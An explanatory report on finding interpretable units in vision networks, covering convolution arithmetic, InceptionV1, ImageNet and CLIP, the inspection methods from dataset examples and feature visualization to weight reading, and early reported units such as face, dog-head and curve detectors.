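# Interpretable Units in Vision Networks Found by Manual Inspection

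## What is a unit in a vision network, and what does it mean to find an interpretable one?

A vision network is a program that takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a judgement about it, often the name of the object shown. It computes this judgement using thousands of small detectors, which researchers call units or neurons. Engineers don't choose what each unit detects. That is a by-product of training, which adjusts millions of numbers until the network's answers are mostly right. Over the past decade or so, researchers have inspected trained networks one unit at a time and reported units that respond to things a person can name, such as curves at a certain angle, dog heads, and Spider-Man. They call these units interpretable. If most units are interpretable, a person could in principle understand a network part by part. If few are, or if the names are wrong, the resulting account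 would explain little about how the network works.

### From pixels to a class label

A computer holds a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel; let 0 stand for black and 1 for white. A convolutional network works on that grid with filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers too, its weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. Then it shifts the filter along and does the same again, until it has covered the whole image. Here is a filter of nine weights with two patches it might land on:

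```
  filter         patch A        patch B
 1  0 -1         1  1  0        0  1  1
 1  0 -1         1  1  0        0  1  1
 1  0 -1         1  1  0        0  1  1
```

Patch A is white on the left and black on the right. Each of its rows gives 1×1 + 0×1 + (−1)×0 = 1, so the total for the three rows is 3. Patch B is the mirror image. Each of its rows gives 1×0 + 0×1 + (−1)×1 = −1, so the total is −3. A plain white patch and a patch with a horizontal edge both give 0, because their left and right columns cancel. A high total therefore indicates a vertical edge with the bright side on the left.

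The network then adds a constant, called the bias, to the score, which gives the pre-activation. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative values to zero, and the result is the activation. With a bias of 0, the activation is 3 for patch A and 0 for patch B. With a bias of −1, it would be 2 for patch A, and a faint edge that scored less than 1 would have an activation of 0.

A filter's weights can be learned instead of chosen by hand. The textbook chapter *Convolutions for Images* first applies a filter with two hand-chosen weights, 1 and −1, to a 6×8-pixel image that is white with a black band down the middle. The filter outputs 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. The chapter then starts from random weights and corrects them a little at a time to bring their output closer to that of the original filter. After ten corrections, the weights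 in one run were 1.04 and −0.93. Training a real network is harder in one respect, because there is no target output for each filter, only the right label for each image, and the corrections have to pass backwards from that label through every layer.

A filter that has slid over a whole image leaves behind a grid of activations, the activation map. Since the weights are the same at every position, the filter picks up its pattern wherever it lies in the picture, a property that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls equivariance to translation. One filter with its map is one channel of a layer, and a "unit" is one such channel. A layer has many of them side by side, and the filters of the next layer run over all their maps at once. In symbols, the activation of a unit at position (i, j) is

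$$a_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} w_{c,u,v}\; x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}\Big)$$

where x is the input, c runs over its channels (red, green and blue for the first layer, the units of the layer before for all others), u and v run over the positions inside the filter, w stands for the weights and b for the bias.

This stacking makes the deeper units interesting and hard to interpret. A weight in the first layer multiplies a pixel value, a weight in the second multiplies something like the amount of vertical edge at one location, and a weight a few layers later multiplies a quantity that nobody has named yet. The region of the image that can affect a unit, called its receptive field, also grows with depth. A unit with a 3×3 filter in the first layer depends on a 3×3 square of pixels, and a unit with a 3×3 filter in the second layer depends on a 5×5 square. Pooling layers speed up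 this growth by keeping only the largest activation in each small block, which shrinks the grid. At the top of the network, a typical classifier averages each map into a single number and computes one weighted sum of these numbers per class. The softmax function then turns the sums into probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

### InceptionV1, ImageNet and CLIP

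Much of the inspection has focused on one network, InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, which had won that year's ImageNet competition. It takes colour images of 224×224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. Most of it is a stack of nine modules, which inspectors call mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling branch in parallel, then joins their outputs. Module mixed3b has 480 units: 128 from the 1×1 filters, 192 from the 3×3, 96 from the 5×5 and 64 from the pooling branch. Each unit has an activation at every point of a 28×28 grid, or 784 numbers per image. The label 3b:379 means unit 379 of that module. Distill, an online journal that published much of this research, puts the network's total at around 10,000 units and describes this as few enough for a group to go through one by one.

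InceptionV1 was accurate for its day. The competition counted an error when the right label was missing from a system's five best guesses. The winning entry averaged seven versions of the network over 144 crops of each image and had an error rate of 6.67%. Inspectors study a single network, and a single version with a single crop had an error rate of 10.07%. Within months, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported 4.94%, below the 5.1% of a human annotator who had practised on the categories.

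InceptionV1 was trained on photographs from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The organizers found candidate images through search engines and paid online workers to check that each one showed the right thing. The ImageNet competition used a subset of 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training images and one label per image. The choice of categories affects what inspectors find. In 2012 the organizers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to make the task finer, and since then 120 of the 1,000 classes have been dogs. Units that respond to snouts, ears and fur are useful for telling a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog. Because each image has a single label, training also favours any property that helps separate the classes, whether it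 belongs to the labelled object or to the background, such as a lawn.

CLIP learns from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers. Each training step takes 32,768 image–text pairs and moves the two lists closer together for matching pairs and further apart for every mismatched pairing. To classify a photograph, a user writes out the names of the candidate classes and picks the one whose list is nearest to the image's. With this method, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the ImageNet training images. Of the eight versions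 Radford and colleagues trained, five use a convolutional network (a ResNet) for images, so "unit" means the same there as in InceptionV1. The other three use a different design, the vision transformer. Because captions name people, places and fictional characters, CLIP's training rewards distinctions that aren't needed to sort images into 1,000 object classes.

### What "interpretable" means

In this report, a unit is interpretable if it responds to a property of the image that a person can put into words. The glossary of *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, similarly defines a meaningful feature as one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", even if the feature is noisy or imperfect.

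A good deal hangs on "genuinely". Someone who calls a unit a dog-head detector may be making any of four claims:

1. When the unit's activation is strong, there is a dog head in the image.
2. The dog head is what makes the activation strong.
3. Nothing else makes it strong.
4. The network uses the unit to recognize dog heads on the way to its answer.

People often treat these as the same, but evidence for one may not settle the others. Olah used unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1 as a test case in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the same research. The photographs that strongly activate the unit show dog heads. But a dog head has a snout, and a kind of fur that may grow nowhere else on the animal, so a detector for either could pick out the same photographs. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the image and measuring the activation. Olah's team had an optimizer build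 an image from scratch to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and the result combined snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head. This favours the head explanation over the fur one, but doesn't show how the unit responds to other images.

Even the association in the first claim holds in only one direction. Every strong activation may come from a dog head while most dog heads leave the unit at zero, for example because it responds only to heads in profile. Someone who wants to use the unit to detect dogs also needs to know about the dogs it misses.

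The edge filter shows how easily the third claim fails. It does detect vertical edges, but a thin white line down the left column of a black patch (rows of 1, 0, 0) also scores 3, the same as the edge in patch A, and so does a soft fade from white to grey to black (rows of 1, 0.5, 0). "Vertical edge" is therefore a fair but incomplete name for the filter. With nine weights, anyone can work this out on paper. A 5×5 unit in mixed3b has 800 weights, on 32 channels that are themselves mixtures of the 256 units of mixed3a, so finding its exceptions requires testing. Some units have large exceptions, such as 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

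A unit can track a property perfectly even if the rest of the network makes little use of its output. The obvious test is to remove the unit. Olah reports that without its unit for right-facing heads and necks, InceptionV1 misclassified animals that face right. The pattern of errors is more informative than their number, because a general drop in accuracy would show that the unit mattered, but not that it mattered for the reason its name suggests.

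### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Naming single units serves a larger aim, which Olah describes as reverse engineering in two steps, first understanding all the units correctly and then understanding the weights between them. The units come first because a reader can't interpret a weight between two units without knowing what they detect. A wrong name for a unit therefore distorts the reading of every connection to it.

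*Zoom In* bases this programme on three claims, which it labels speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, and a single unit is the simplest case. This means that where single units are hard to interpret, some combination of them may still be interpretable. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. In one example, window units excite a car unit in the upper part of its receptive field and wheel units excite it in the lower part, much as a person might have designed it. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

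Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the support for their three claims is uneven. For features, they cite thousands of hours spent studying individual units and a few cases worked out in detail. Their evidence for universality, which they call anecdotal, is that a couple of simple features recur in several network designs and in networks trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. They think the research programme could continue without universality, but inspectors might then have to settle for studying a handful of important networks and hope that these stop changing every year. They compare their claims to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which held up and one of which was badly wrong.

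Researchers disagreed about the first claim well before the essay appeared. The essay notes that some consider the existence of meaningful units almost trivial, while others believe that earlier reports of such units were mistaken. The doubters question different parts of the fourfold claim above. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet lean towards texture. This is a doubt about causes, because many supposed object detectors would then be detecting fur or feathers. The essay also cites work suggesting that meaningful features, where they exist, are less important than uninterpretable ones, which is a doubt about use. Olah and colleagues suspect that researchers disagree partly because they lack words to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

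Olah observes that machine learning also has no tradition of evaluating claims of this kind, and Distill asked readers to treat the whole series as "early stage exploratory research". *Zoom In* proposes borrowing a standard from natural science, in which researchers study the network as they would an organism and make falsifiable statements about small parts of it. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited, and can then test the prediction by editing them.

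## How does an inspector work out what a unit responds to?

An inspector starts with a unit's label, such as 4b:409, and tries to describe in words what the unit responds to. The usual procedure has seven steps, from looking at photographs to reading the unit's weights. The later steps take more work but can expose mistakes that the earlier ones miss. Unit 4b:409, Olah's test case, shows what each step adds, because it could be a detector for dog heads, for snouts or for a kind of fur found only on heads.

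Part of the procedure comes from neuroscience, where researchers show an animal pictures and record the response of a single cell. Olah and colleagues describe dataset examples, synthetic stimuli and tuning curves as classic neuroscience methods. Reading the weights is newer, and is possible because every weight in an artificial network is available. Neuroscientists can map which cells connect, but as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues point out in *Visualizing Weights* (2021), such a map doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or by how much.

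### The strongest dataset examples

A program runs a dataset through the network, records the unit's highest activation in each image, and sorts the images by that value. The inspector then looks at the top images, each usually cropped to the patch that produced the activation.

These are real images, so they show what the unit responds to in practice, but not which part of the crop matters. The photographs for 4b:409 would look the same if it were a snout detector with a large receptive field. An automatic label based on correlation can go wrong in the same way. Unit 3b:372 correlates best with cats, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues think it detects whiskers that point left (*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, 2020).

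The sample is also tiny and comes only from the top of the unit's activation range. Someone who looks at the top nine of InceptionV1's training images has seen about one in 142,000.

### Building an image that excites the unit

Feature visualization replaces the search through existing images with an optimizer that makes a new one. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert turned it into a standard tool in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The optimizer looks for the image x that maximizes the unit's activation, summed over all positions:

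$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{i,j} a_{i,j}(x)$$

It starts from random noise. At each step it calculates how the sum would change if each pixel became slightly brighter (the gradient), and moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \sum_{i,j} a_{i,j}(x)$$

where η is the step size. An inspector can also maximize the activation at a single position, which gives one copy of the pattern instead of a tiling.

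The vertical-edge filter from the previous section is a simple example. Its pre-activation is a weighted sum of pixels, so the gradient for each pixel is its weight. The optimization starts from a grey patch, with every pixel at 0.5, and uses a step size of 0.1. Each step brightens the left column by 0.1 and darkens the right column by 0.1. After five steps, the left column is white, the right is black and the score has risen from 0 to 3, the maximum. The middle column stays grey because its weights are zero, so the picture shows which pixels affect the score. But a thin white line on black also scores 3, and the optimization did not produce that image.

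For a unit several layers up, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program must recalculate it at every step, working backwards through the layers. A more serious problem is that this plain version produces mostly fine-grained noise, which activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything in a photograph. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the noise to pooling layers and filters that skip positions, which both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

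The remedy is regularization, which means constraining the optimizer to more natural images. There are three main kinds:

- **Frequency penalties** punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They suppress noise, but also genuine edges.
- **Transformation robustness** shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up.
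- **Learned priors** restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. The results look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second network.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, combined several new regularizers to get more recognizable pictures. The 2017 recipe relies mainly on transformations, along with a change in how the optimizer represents the image. The optimizer adjusts the strengths of waves, from coarse to fine, that add up to the image, rather than adjusting pixels. The recipe scales these waves to equal energy and separates colours that usually vary together. The optimizer takes 2,560 steps using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. Before each step, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales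 it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. However, inspectors had trouble getting feature visualization to work at all on the largest CLIP models, for reasons that remain unclear.

The method is attractive because it supports a causal claim. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) argues that every pixel that differs from the starting noise changed because the change raised the unit's activation. This argument is most convincing when regularization is weak, since a strong prior also shapes the image. There is a separate dispute about whether such extreme images are a fair guide to the unit's ordinary behaviour.

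For 4b:409, this step separates the candidates better than the photographs do. A fur detector should produce a texture with no clear layout, and a snout detector should produce snouts with little around them. The image it produced is laid out like a head, which favours the head description. But this evidence is not enough on its own, as another dog-related unit shows.

### Several images instead of one

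Ordinary optimization of unit 4a:143 gives an image with eyes and downward curves, which looks like the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* then generated several images that had to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all of them had fur. The dataset examples were also consistent with a response to fur, and included a spoon close enough to dog fur in texture and colour to excite the unit.

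To make the images differ, the optimizer needs a measure of similarity. For each image it calculates a table G, called a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units in a layer is active at the same positions:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\; a_j(x,y)$$

Here x and y are positions, and i and j are units. Since the sum discards position, G describes the image's textures and parts but not their locations. To get the diversity term, the program writes out each image's table as one long list, t, and compares the lists of every pair of images, p and q:

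$$D = -\sum_{p \neq q} \frac{t_p \cdot t_q}{\lVert t_p \rVert\, \lVert t_q \rVert}$$

The fraction is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common, so the minus sign makes the term larger when the lists differ more. The optimizer maximizes this term and the unit's activation together.

If a pattern appears in every image despite the pressure to vary, it is probably necessary. The case for 4b:409 as a head detector rests partly on the eyes in its optimized image, so it matters whether eyes would appear in all of its diverse images. However, the pressure to vary can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, just to make the images differ, and it may not divide a unit's preferences in a natural way. For example, unit 5a:9 responds to many kinds of ball, but its diverse images don't sort neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls.

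A later variant, faceted feature visualization, lets the inspector choose the variation. It suits units that respond to several distinct kinds of image, or facets, where ordinary optimization tends to draw one facet or blend several into nonsense. The inspector collects images on a theme, such as faces or printed text, and trains a linear classifier, or probe, to tell them from other photographs by the activations in an early layer. The optimizer then maximizes

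$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where g(x) is the list of early activations, f turns that list into the activation of the unit under study, w is the list of probe weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first part is the usual objective. The second part rewards activations typical of the theme, but only to the extent that they affect the unit. Suppose the probe gives an early unit a weight of 2 because it is active on text. If a change in that early unit has no effect on f, its gradient is 0 and so is its reward. A simpler bonus, wᵀg(x), would reward it anyway, and in practice the images it produces are far worse.

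An inspector who suspected that 4b:409 also responds to fur could use photographs of pelts as the theme. If the optimizer then produced a clean image of fur that strongly excited the unit, that would be evidence against the head description. Failure to produce one would be weaker evidence in the description's favor, because the optimizer might have missed the right image.

### The rest of the activation range

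So far the inspector has seen only images that excite the unit about as much as possible. Most activations in the network are weaker, and a unit might respond to something else at those levels. To find out, the inspector samples images from the unit's whole activation range, including negative pre-activations, and lays them out in order.

Images that activate the unit less strongly help show what it detects. If 4b:409 detects heads, its middling activations should come from heads that are blurred, partly hidden or turned away, and perhaps from the heads of similar animals. Shaggy rugs in the middle of the range would suggest that it detects fur. Images with strongly negative pre-activations show what suppresses the unit, which neither the top photographs nor the ordinary optimized image can reveal. But like the first step, this one gives only a single activation for each crop and doesn't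 show what in the crop caused it.

An inspector who expects a unit to respond to dog heads may see them in unclear images. Blind labelling guards against this. Someone sorts the sampled images into categories chosen in advance, such as "dog head", "other animal" and "neither", without seeing the unit's activations. The inspector then compares the labels with the activations.

The result is usually a conditional-probability plot. To make one, the inspector divides the range between the lowest and highest activation into bins of equal width and draws the same number of images from each. Equal numbers matter because activations cluster around zero and become exponentially rarer towards the extremes, so a plain random sample would contain almost no strong ones. Filling the end bins can mean checking millions of images. For each bin k, the plot shows the share of images with each label:

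$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{bin } k) = \frac{\text{images in bin } k \text{ with that label}}{\text{images labelled in bin } k}$$

This is the unit's precision at each level of activation, or how often the thing is there when the unit is active to that degree. Recall is the reverse, the share of all dog heads that activate the unit. The plot doesn't show it, as a made-up example makes clear. Suppose a million image patches fall into just two bins:

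| Bin | Patches | Dog heads | Share of dog heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong activation | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Near zero | 999,000 | 9,990 | 1% |

With 100 patches from each bin, a labeller would find about 95 dog heads in the strong bin and one in the lower bin. The plot would look like strong support for a dog-head detector, but the unit responds strongly to only 950 of 10,940 dog heads, a recall of under 9%. Correcting for the sizes of the bins doesn't help much, because the estimated recall then depends on one or two labels. It would fall below 5% if the labeller happened to find two dog heads in the lower bin's sample, and rise to 100% if the labeller found none.

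To study recall, the inspector can gather pictures of dog heads, for example through an image search, and plot the activations they produce. This works for rare subjects, provided that the search results are typical of the category. The inspector can also weight each bin by its activation multiplied by its frequency, which is its contribution to the unit's average output. Patches with zero activation then drop out. Rather than recall, this measures how much of the unit's output comes from dog heads.

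### Synthetic stimuli and tuning curves

Photographs vary in many ways at once. To isolate one property, the inspector draws images that differ only in that property and plots the unit's activation against it, which gives a tuning curve. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used this method on units that respond to fine texture on one side of an image and coarse texture on the other. It varied the angle of the boundary between the textures and the ratio of their frequencies. Varying the ratio showed whether a unit still preferred the same angle when the textures changed.

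Curves and textures are easy to draw to order. Dog heads are not, but Olah and colleagues suggest rendering them from a 3D model, which an inspector can turn to any angle. For 4b:409, a few edited heads would also set the three descriptions against each other. This is what each description predicts:

| Stimulus | Head detector | Snout detector | Head-fur detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete head | strong | strong | strong |
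| Snout on a plain background | weak | strong | weak |
| Patch of head fur | weak | weak | strong |
| Snout, eyes and fur in the wrong places | weak | strong | strong |

The last row is the most useful because all the parts are present and only the arrangement is wrong. A real unit's response might fall between "strong" and "weak", which would mean the description needs refining. This step would show most directly what the unit responds to, but Olah's published case for 4b:409 consists of the photographs and the optimized image.

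A tuning curve covers only the properties the inspector thought to vary. Drawn images may also lack something that photographs always contain, so a weak response can result from a poor drawing rather than a wrong description. For quick informal tests, the software that Yosinski and colleagues released in 2015 displays every layer's activations for live webcam video, so a user can move something in front of the camera and watch which units react.

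### Attribution to the previous layer

Another way to find out why a particular photograph excites a unit is to trace the activation back one layer. Apart from the bias, the pre-activation is a sum of weights times inputs, so each product in it is the contribution of one input at one position:

$$r_{c,u,v} = w_{c,u,v}\; x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}$$

with the same symbols as in the formula for a unit's activation. For 4b:409, the inputs come from mixed4a or from the small intermediate layers inside mixed4b. If the largest contributions for a photograph came from units for eyes, snouts and fur at suitable positions, that would support the head description. Contributions from fur units alone would undermine it. Since a list of hundreds of contributions is hard to read, inspectors often give the optimizer the whole list as a target. It then draws an image that activates the earlier units in those proportions,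 which shows the parts of the photograph that counted. Taking absolute values first brings in the inputs that held the unit back.

The arithmetic is exact for one layer, but it can mislead because attribution doesn't count the absence of something that would have inhibited the unit. With the edge filter, patch A from the previous section, white with a black right-hand column, scores 3, all of it from the three white pixels on the left. The black pixels on the right contribute 0 because their value is 0, even though turning them white would bring the score down to 0. A thin white line on black gets exactly the same contributions.

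In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus covered part of the photograph. When the cover hid the structure that their visualization had highlighted, the unit's activity dropped sharply. The method doesn't require the network's weights and works on units in any layer. For 4b:409, an inspector could cover the snout and then the eyes. But the cover adds edges to the image, so its shape and colour can affect the result.

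### Reading the weights in and out

Unlike attribution, which explains one image at a time, the weights are the same for all images. The weights between two layers form an array with four indices: horizontal position, vertical position, input unit and output unit. Each pair of input and output units has a small grid of weights, such as 5×5, which shows where the earlier unit excites the later one and where it inhibits it.

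A weight means little without knowing what two units it connects, so diagrams show each unit as its optimized image. *An Overview of Early Vision* compares these images to variable names in a program and adds that they don't capture all of a unit's behaviour.

A head detector's weight grids should show a layout, with eye units exciting it in one area and snout units in another, while a fur detector should have weights from fur units spread over the whole grid. Olah and colleagues found such layouts in a group of dog-head units. Some of these respond to a head with a neck, and their weights for the head are positive only on the side where it should be. Outgoing weights give another clue. If the units that depend most on 4b:409 detect whole dogs or particular breeds, it plausibly detects heads for them, although a fur detector would be useful to them too.

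Weights are harder to read in InceptionV1 because its 3×3 and 5×5 filters receive their input through narrow layers of 1×1 filters, whose units often mix unrelated things. Inspectors skip these layers by multiplying the weights on either side, which gives what Voss and colleagues call expanded weights. For unit 3b:208, which detects a lack of colour in the centre, expanding the weights back to an earlier layer makes the pattern much clearer. But the multiplication ignores the ReLU, which can hide real effects. Suppose an early unit has a weight of +1 to unit L and −1 to unit R, and L and R each feed a later unit with a weight of +1. The expanded weight is 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0, so the early unit seems to have no influence. But when its activation is 1, L outputs 1, the ReLU sets R to 0, and the later unit receives 1. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in 3b:345, a unit that detects boundaries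 between objects.

There are also too many weights to read. One shortcut is non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates all the grids of a unit as mixtures of a few:

$$W_{(u,v),\,c} \approx \sum_{k} S_{(u,v),\,k}\, H_{k,c}, \qquad H_{k,c} \geq 0$$

Each row of H is a group of input units that act alike, and each column of S is a grid showing where that group excites or inhibits the unit. With three groups, a program can display the grids as the red, green and blue channels of one small picture. But a group can mix unrelated things. More often, inspectors read only the largest weights. Voss and colleagues don't know how much the many small weights contribute, and suspect they may be important where units have several meanings.

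Units with several meanings are a bigger obstacle in later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) notes that they limited earlier attempts to trace circuits there. It describes an alternative that starts from a direction instead of a unit, switches that direction off, and looks for the direction in the next layer that changes most. Language model research has the same problem. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, weights are hard to read directly partly because of superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by training models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each unit has only a few connections to read. This requires training a new model, so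 it can't be used to study InceptionV1 as it is.

### How many steps a unit gets

Few units go through all seven steps. *An Overview of Early Vision* says that some units received article-length studies and many others only a few minutes. The early steps take an inspector little time because a program can run them for every unit in advance. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* already offered optimized images for all units from mixed3a to mixed5b. In April 2020 OpenAI extended this to eight widely studied vision networks with Microscope, a website that it hoped would help researchers examine units and share what they found. According to InfoQ (2020), the site displayed each network as a graph of layers and provided optimized images, the dataset images that excited units strongly, and plots of the units' responses to families of synthetic images.

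Blind labelling and custom stimuli take much longer than examining photographs and an optimized image. Olah and colleagues consider those two together quite a strong argument, because the optimized image provides a causal link and the photographs can reveal a second kind of stimulus. They add that synthetic tests become laborious for abstract units, while the weights remain comparatively easy to check.

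## Which units have been found in networks trained to classify images?

Between 2011 and 2015, four groups of researchers, each using a different method, reported units that respond to faces, text, animals or furniture. In 2020, Olah's team sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. Since then, some researchers have turned to vision transformers, where single units have proved harder to name.

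### Early finds, 2011 to 2015

The earliest of the four studies, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), trained a network without labels. The network had a billion weights and learned to reproduce frames from 10 million YouTube videos, one frame per video. Training also penalized strong activations, so that few neurons would be very active for any one frame. The network's weights differ from one position to the next, so it isn't convolutional, and a "neuron" in it covers one part of the image and is not a channel.

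Le and colleagues looked for a face neuron by measuring how well each neuron separated faces from everything else in a test set of 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, so the neuron roughly halves the number of errors, from about 13,000 to 6,800.

Choosing the best of many neurons on the test images inflates the measured accuracy, since some neuron will do fairly well by luck. But the same selection in the untrained network gave only 67%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters cut from the training images reached 74%. When Le and colleagues removed every training image in which face-detection software found a face and trained again, the best neuron scored 72.5%. Most of the gain from training therefore depended on faces in the training images. They found a cat-face neuron and a human-body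 neuron in the same way, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%. All three are detectors only in a loose sense, since even the face neuron misclassifies almost one image in five.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. For each unit, they collected the nine strongest activations and traced each one back to the pixels with a deconvnet, which sets all other activations in the layer to zero and passes the remaining one back through the same filters, layer by layer. Pooling discards the position of each maximum, so the method records these positions during the forward pass and uses them when going backward. The result resembles a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most stand out.

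In the second layer, units responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. The third layer had units for mesh patterns and text, the fourth for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth for keyboards and whole dogs in varied poses. Zeiler and Fergus displayed a random sample of units from each of these layers rather than choosing the clearest ones. The nine images for one unit seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the unit responded to grass in the background.

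The experiment described earlier, which covered parts of photographs, also recorded the network's answer. In a picture of a car, the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to writing on the bodywork, but covering a wheel harmed the answer more than covering the writing did. The unit's response was therefore a poor guide to what the classification depended on.

In both studies, the researchers named the units themselves. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) instead paid online workers to name them. They studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms and offices. Each photograph was labelled with the kind of place but not with the objects in it. They compared this network with one of the same design trained on ImageNet.

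In one study, researchers first measured how much of a picture each unit responds to. They took the images that activated the unit most, moved a small patch of random pixels to about 5,000 positions on each one, and recorded where the activation changed. In the last convolutional layer, the region that affected a unit's activation was about 72 pixels wide, although the unit's connections reach across 195. This let them mark the part of each photograph that activated the unit.

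Workers saw the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, marked out in this way. They typed a name for the common theme, flagged the images that did not fit it, and chose one of six levels for the theme, from simple colours to whole scenes. Each set contained three images that strongly suppressed the unit, which workers also had to flag, to check that they were paying attention. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three-quarters of their images.

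The last convolutional layer of the places network has 256 units, and Zhou and colleagues counted 141 that detect objects. Fifteen respond to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. The ImageNet network has 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' legs and bodies. To find out why units detect these objects, Zhou and colleagues used 8,220 scene photographs in which people had labelled every object. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how common it is in the photographs, but at 0.84 with how often it is the most useful object for recognizing a kind of place. This suggests that training produces units for things that help with the task, whether or not anyone labelled them.

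The workers based their names on each unit's strongest activations, which can mislead, as *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* shows. With the live webcam software described earlier, Yosinski and colleagues found units for faces, shoulders, text, fruit and flowers in an ImageNet classifier, although its 1,000 classes include neither faces nor text. The nine training images that most strongly activate unit 151 of the fifth layer all show human faces, but the unit also responds to a cat and to lions. The top nine images for unit 2 of the same layer all show dog faces, but that unit also responds to flowers printed on a blanket. The first unit could fairly easily be renamed "animal or human face", but there is no obvious name that covers both dog faces and printed flowers.

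### The early layers of InceptionV1

The first five layers of InceptionV1 are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. Olah's team went through all of their units and grouped those that seemed to detect variants of the same thing, such as one pattern at a dozen angles. These are some of the main families:

| Layer | Family | What the units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | An edge or fine stripes at one angle |
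| conv2d0 | Colour contrast | One colour beside a nearly opposite one, such as blue and yellow |
| conv2d1 | Complex Gabors | An edge at one angle, whichever side is lighter |
| conv2d2 | Lines | A single, longer line |
| conv2d2 | Early shapes | Tiny curves, corners, diverging lines and, in one unit, a tiny circle |
| conv2d2 | Textures | Hatching, and coarse or fine patterns |
| mixed3a | Black and white | The absence of colour |
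| mixed3a | Small circles and eyes | Small round shapes |
| mixed3a | Triangles | Lines that meet at angles |
| mixed3b | Boundaries | The transition from one object to another |
| mixed3b | Oriented fur | Fur that parts, like the hair on a head |
| mixed3b | Curve-based shapes | Circles, spirals and S-shapes |

Two other families, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, received studies of their own.

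Gabor filters and colour-contrast units dominate the first layer of every vision network the team examined. In InceptionV1 they are messier than usual. The team suspects the training signal did not reach the first layer well, since the network predates some techniques that now make deep networks easier to train.

Complex Gabors combine Gabor filters to detect an edge regardless of which side is lighter. The vertical-edge filter in the first section scores 3 on a patch that is white on the left and −3 on its mirror image. The ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so the mirror image gives the same activation as a blank patch. InceptionV1's Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are the negatives of each other, and the negative of the edge filter would have the opposite scores. A unit in the next layer that adds the two activations gets 3 + 0 for the first patch, 0 + 3 for the mirror image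 and 0 for a blank one. Real complex Gabors combine more than two filters, which also makes them less sensitive to the edge's exact position.

About a quarter of the units in conv2d2 detect lines. These and the layer's other shape units are still crude, and respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern. For instance, a line detector responds somewhat to a short curve that touches its preferred line at one point.

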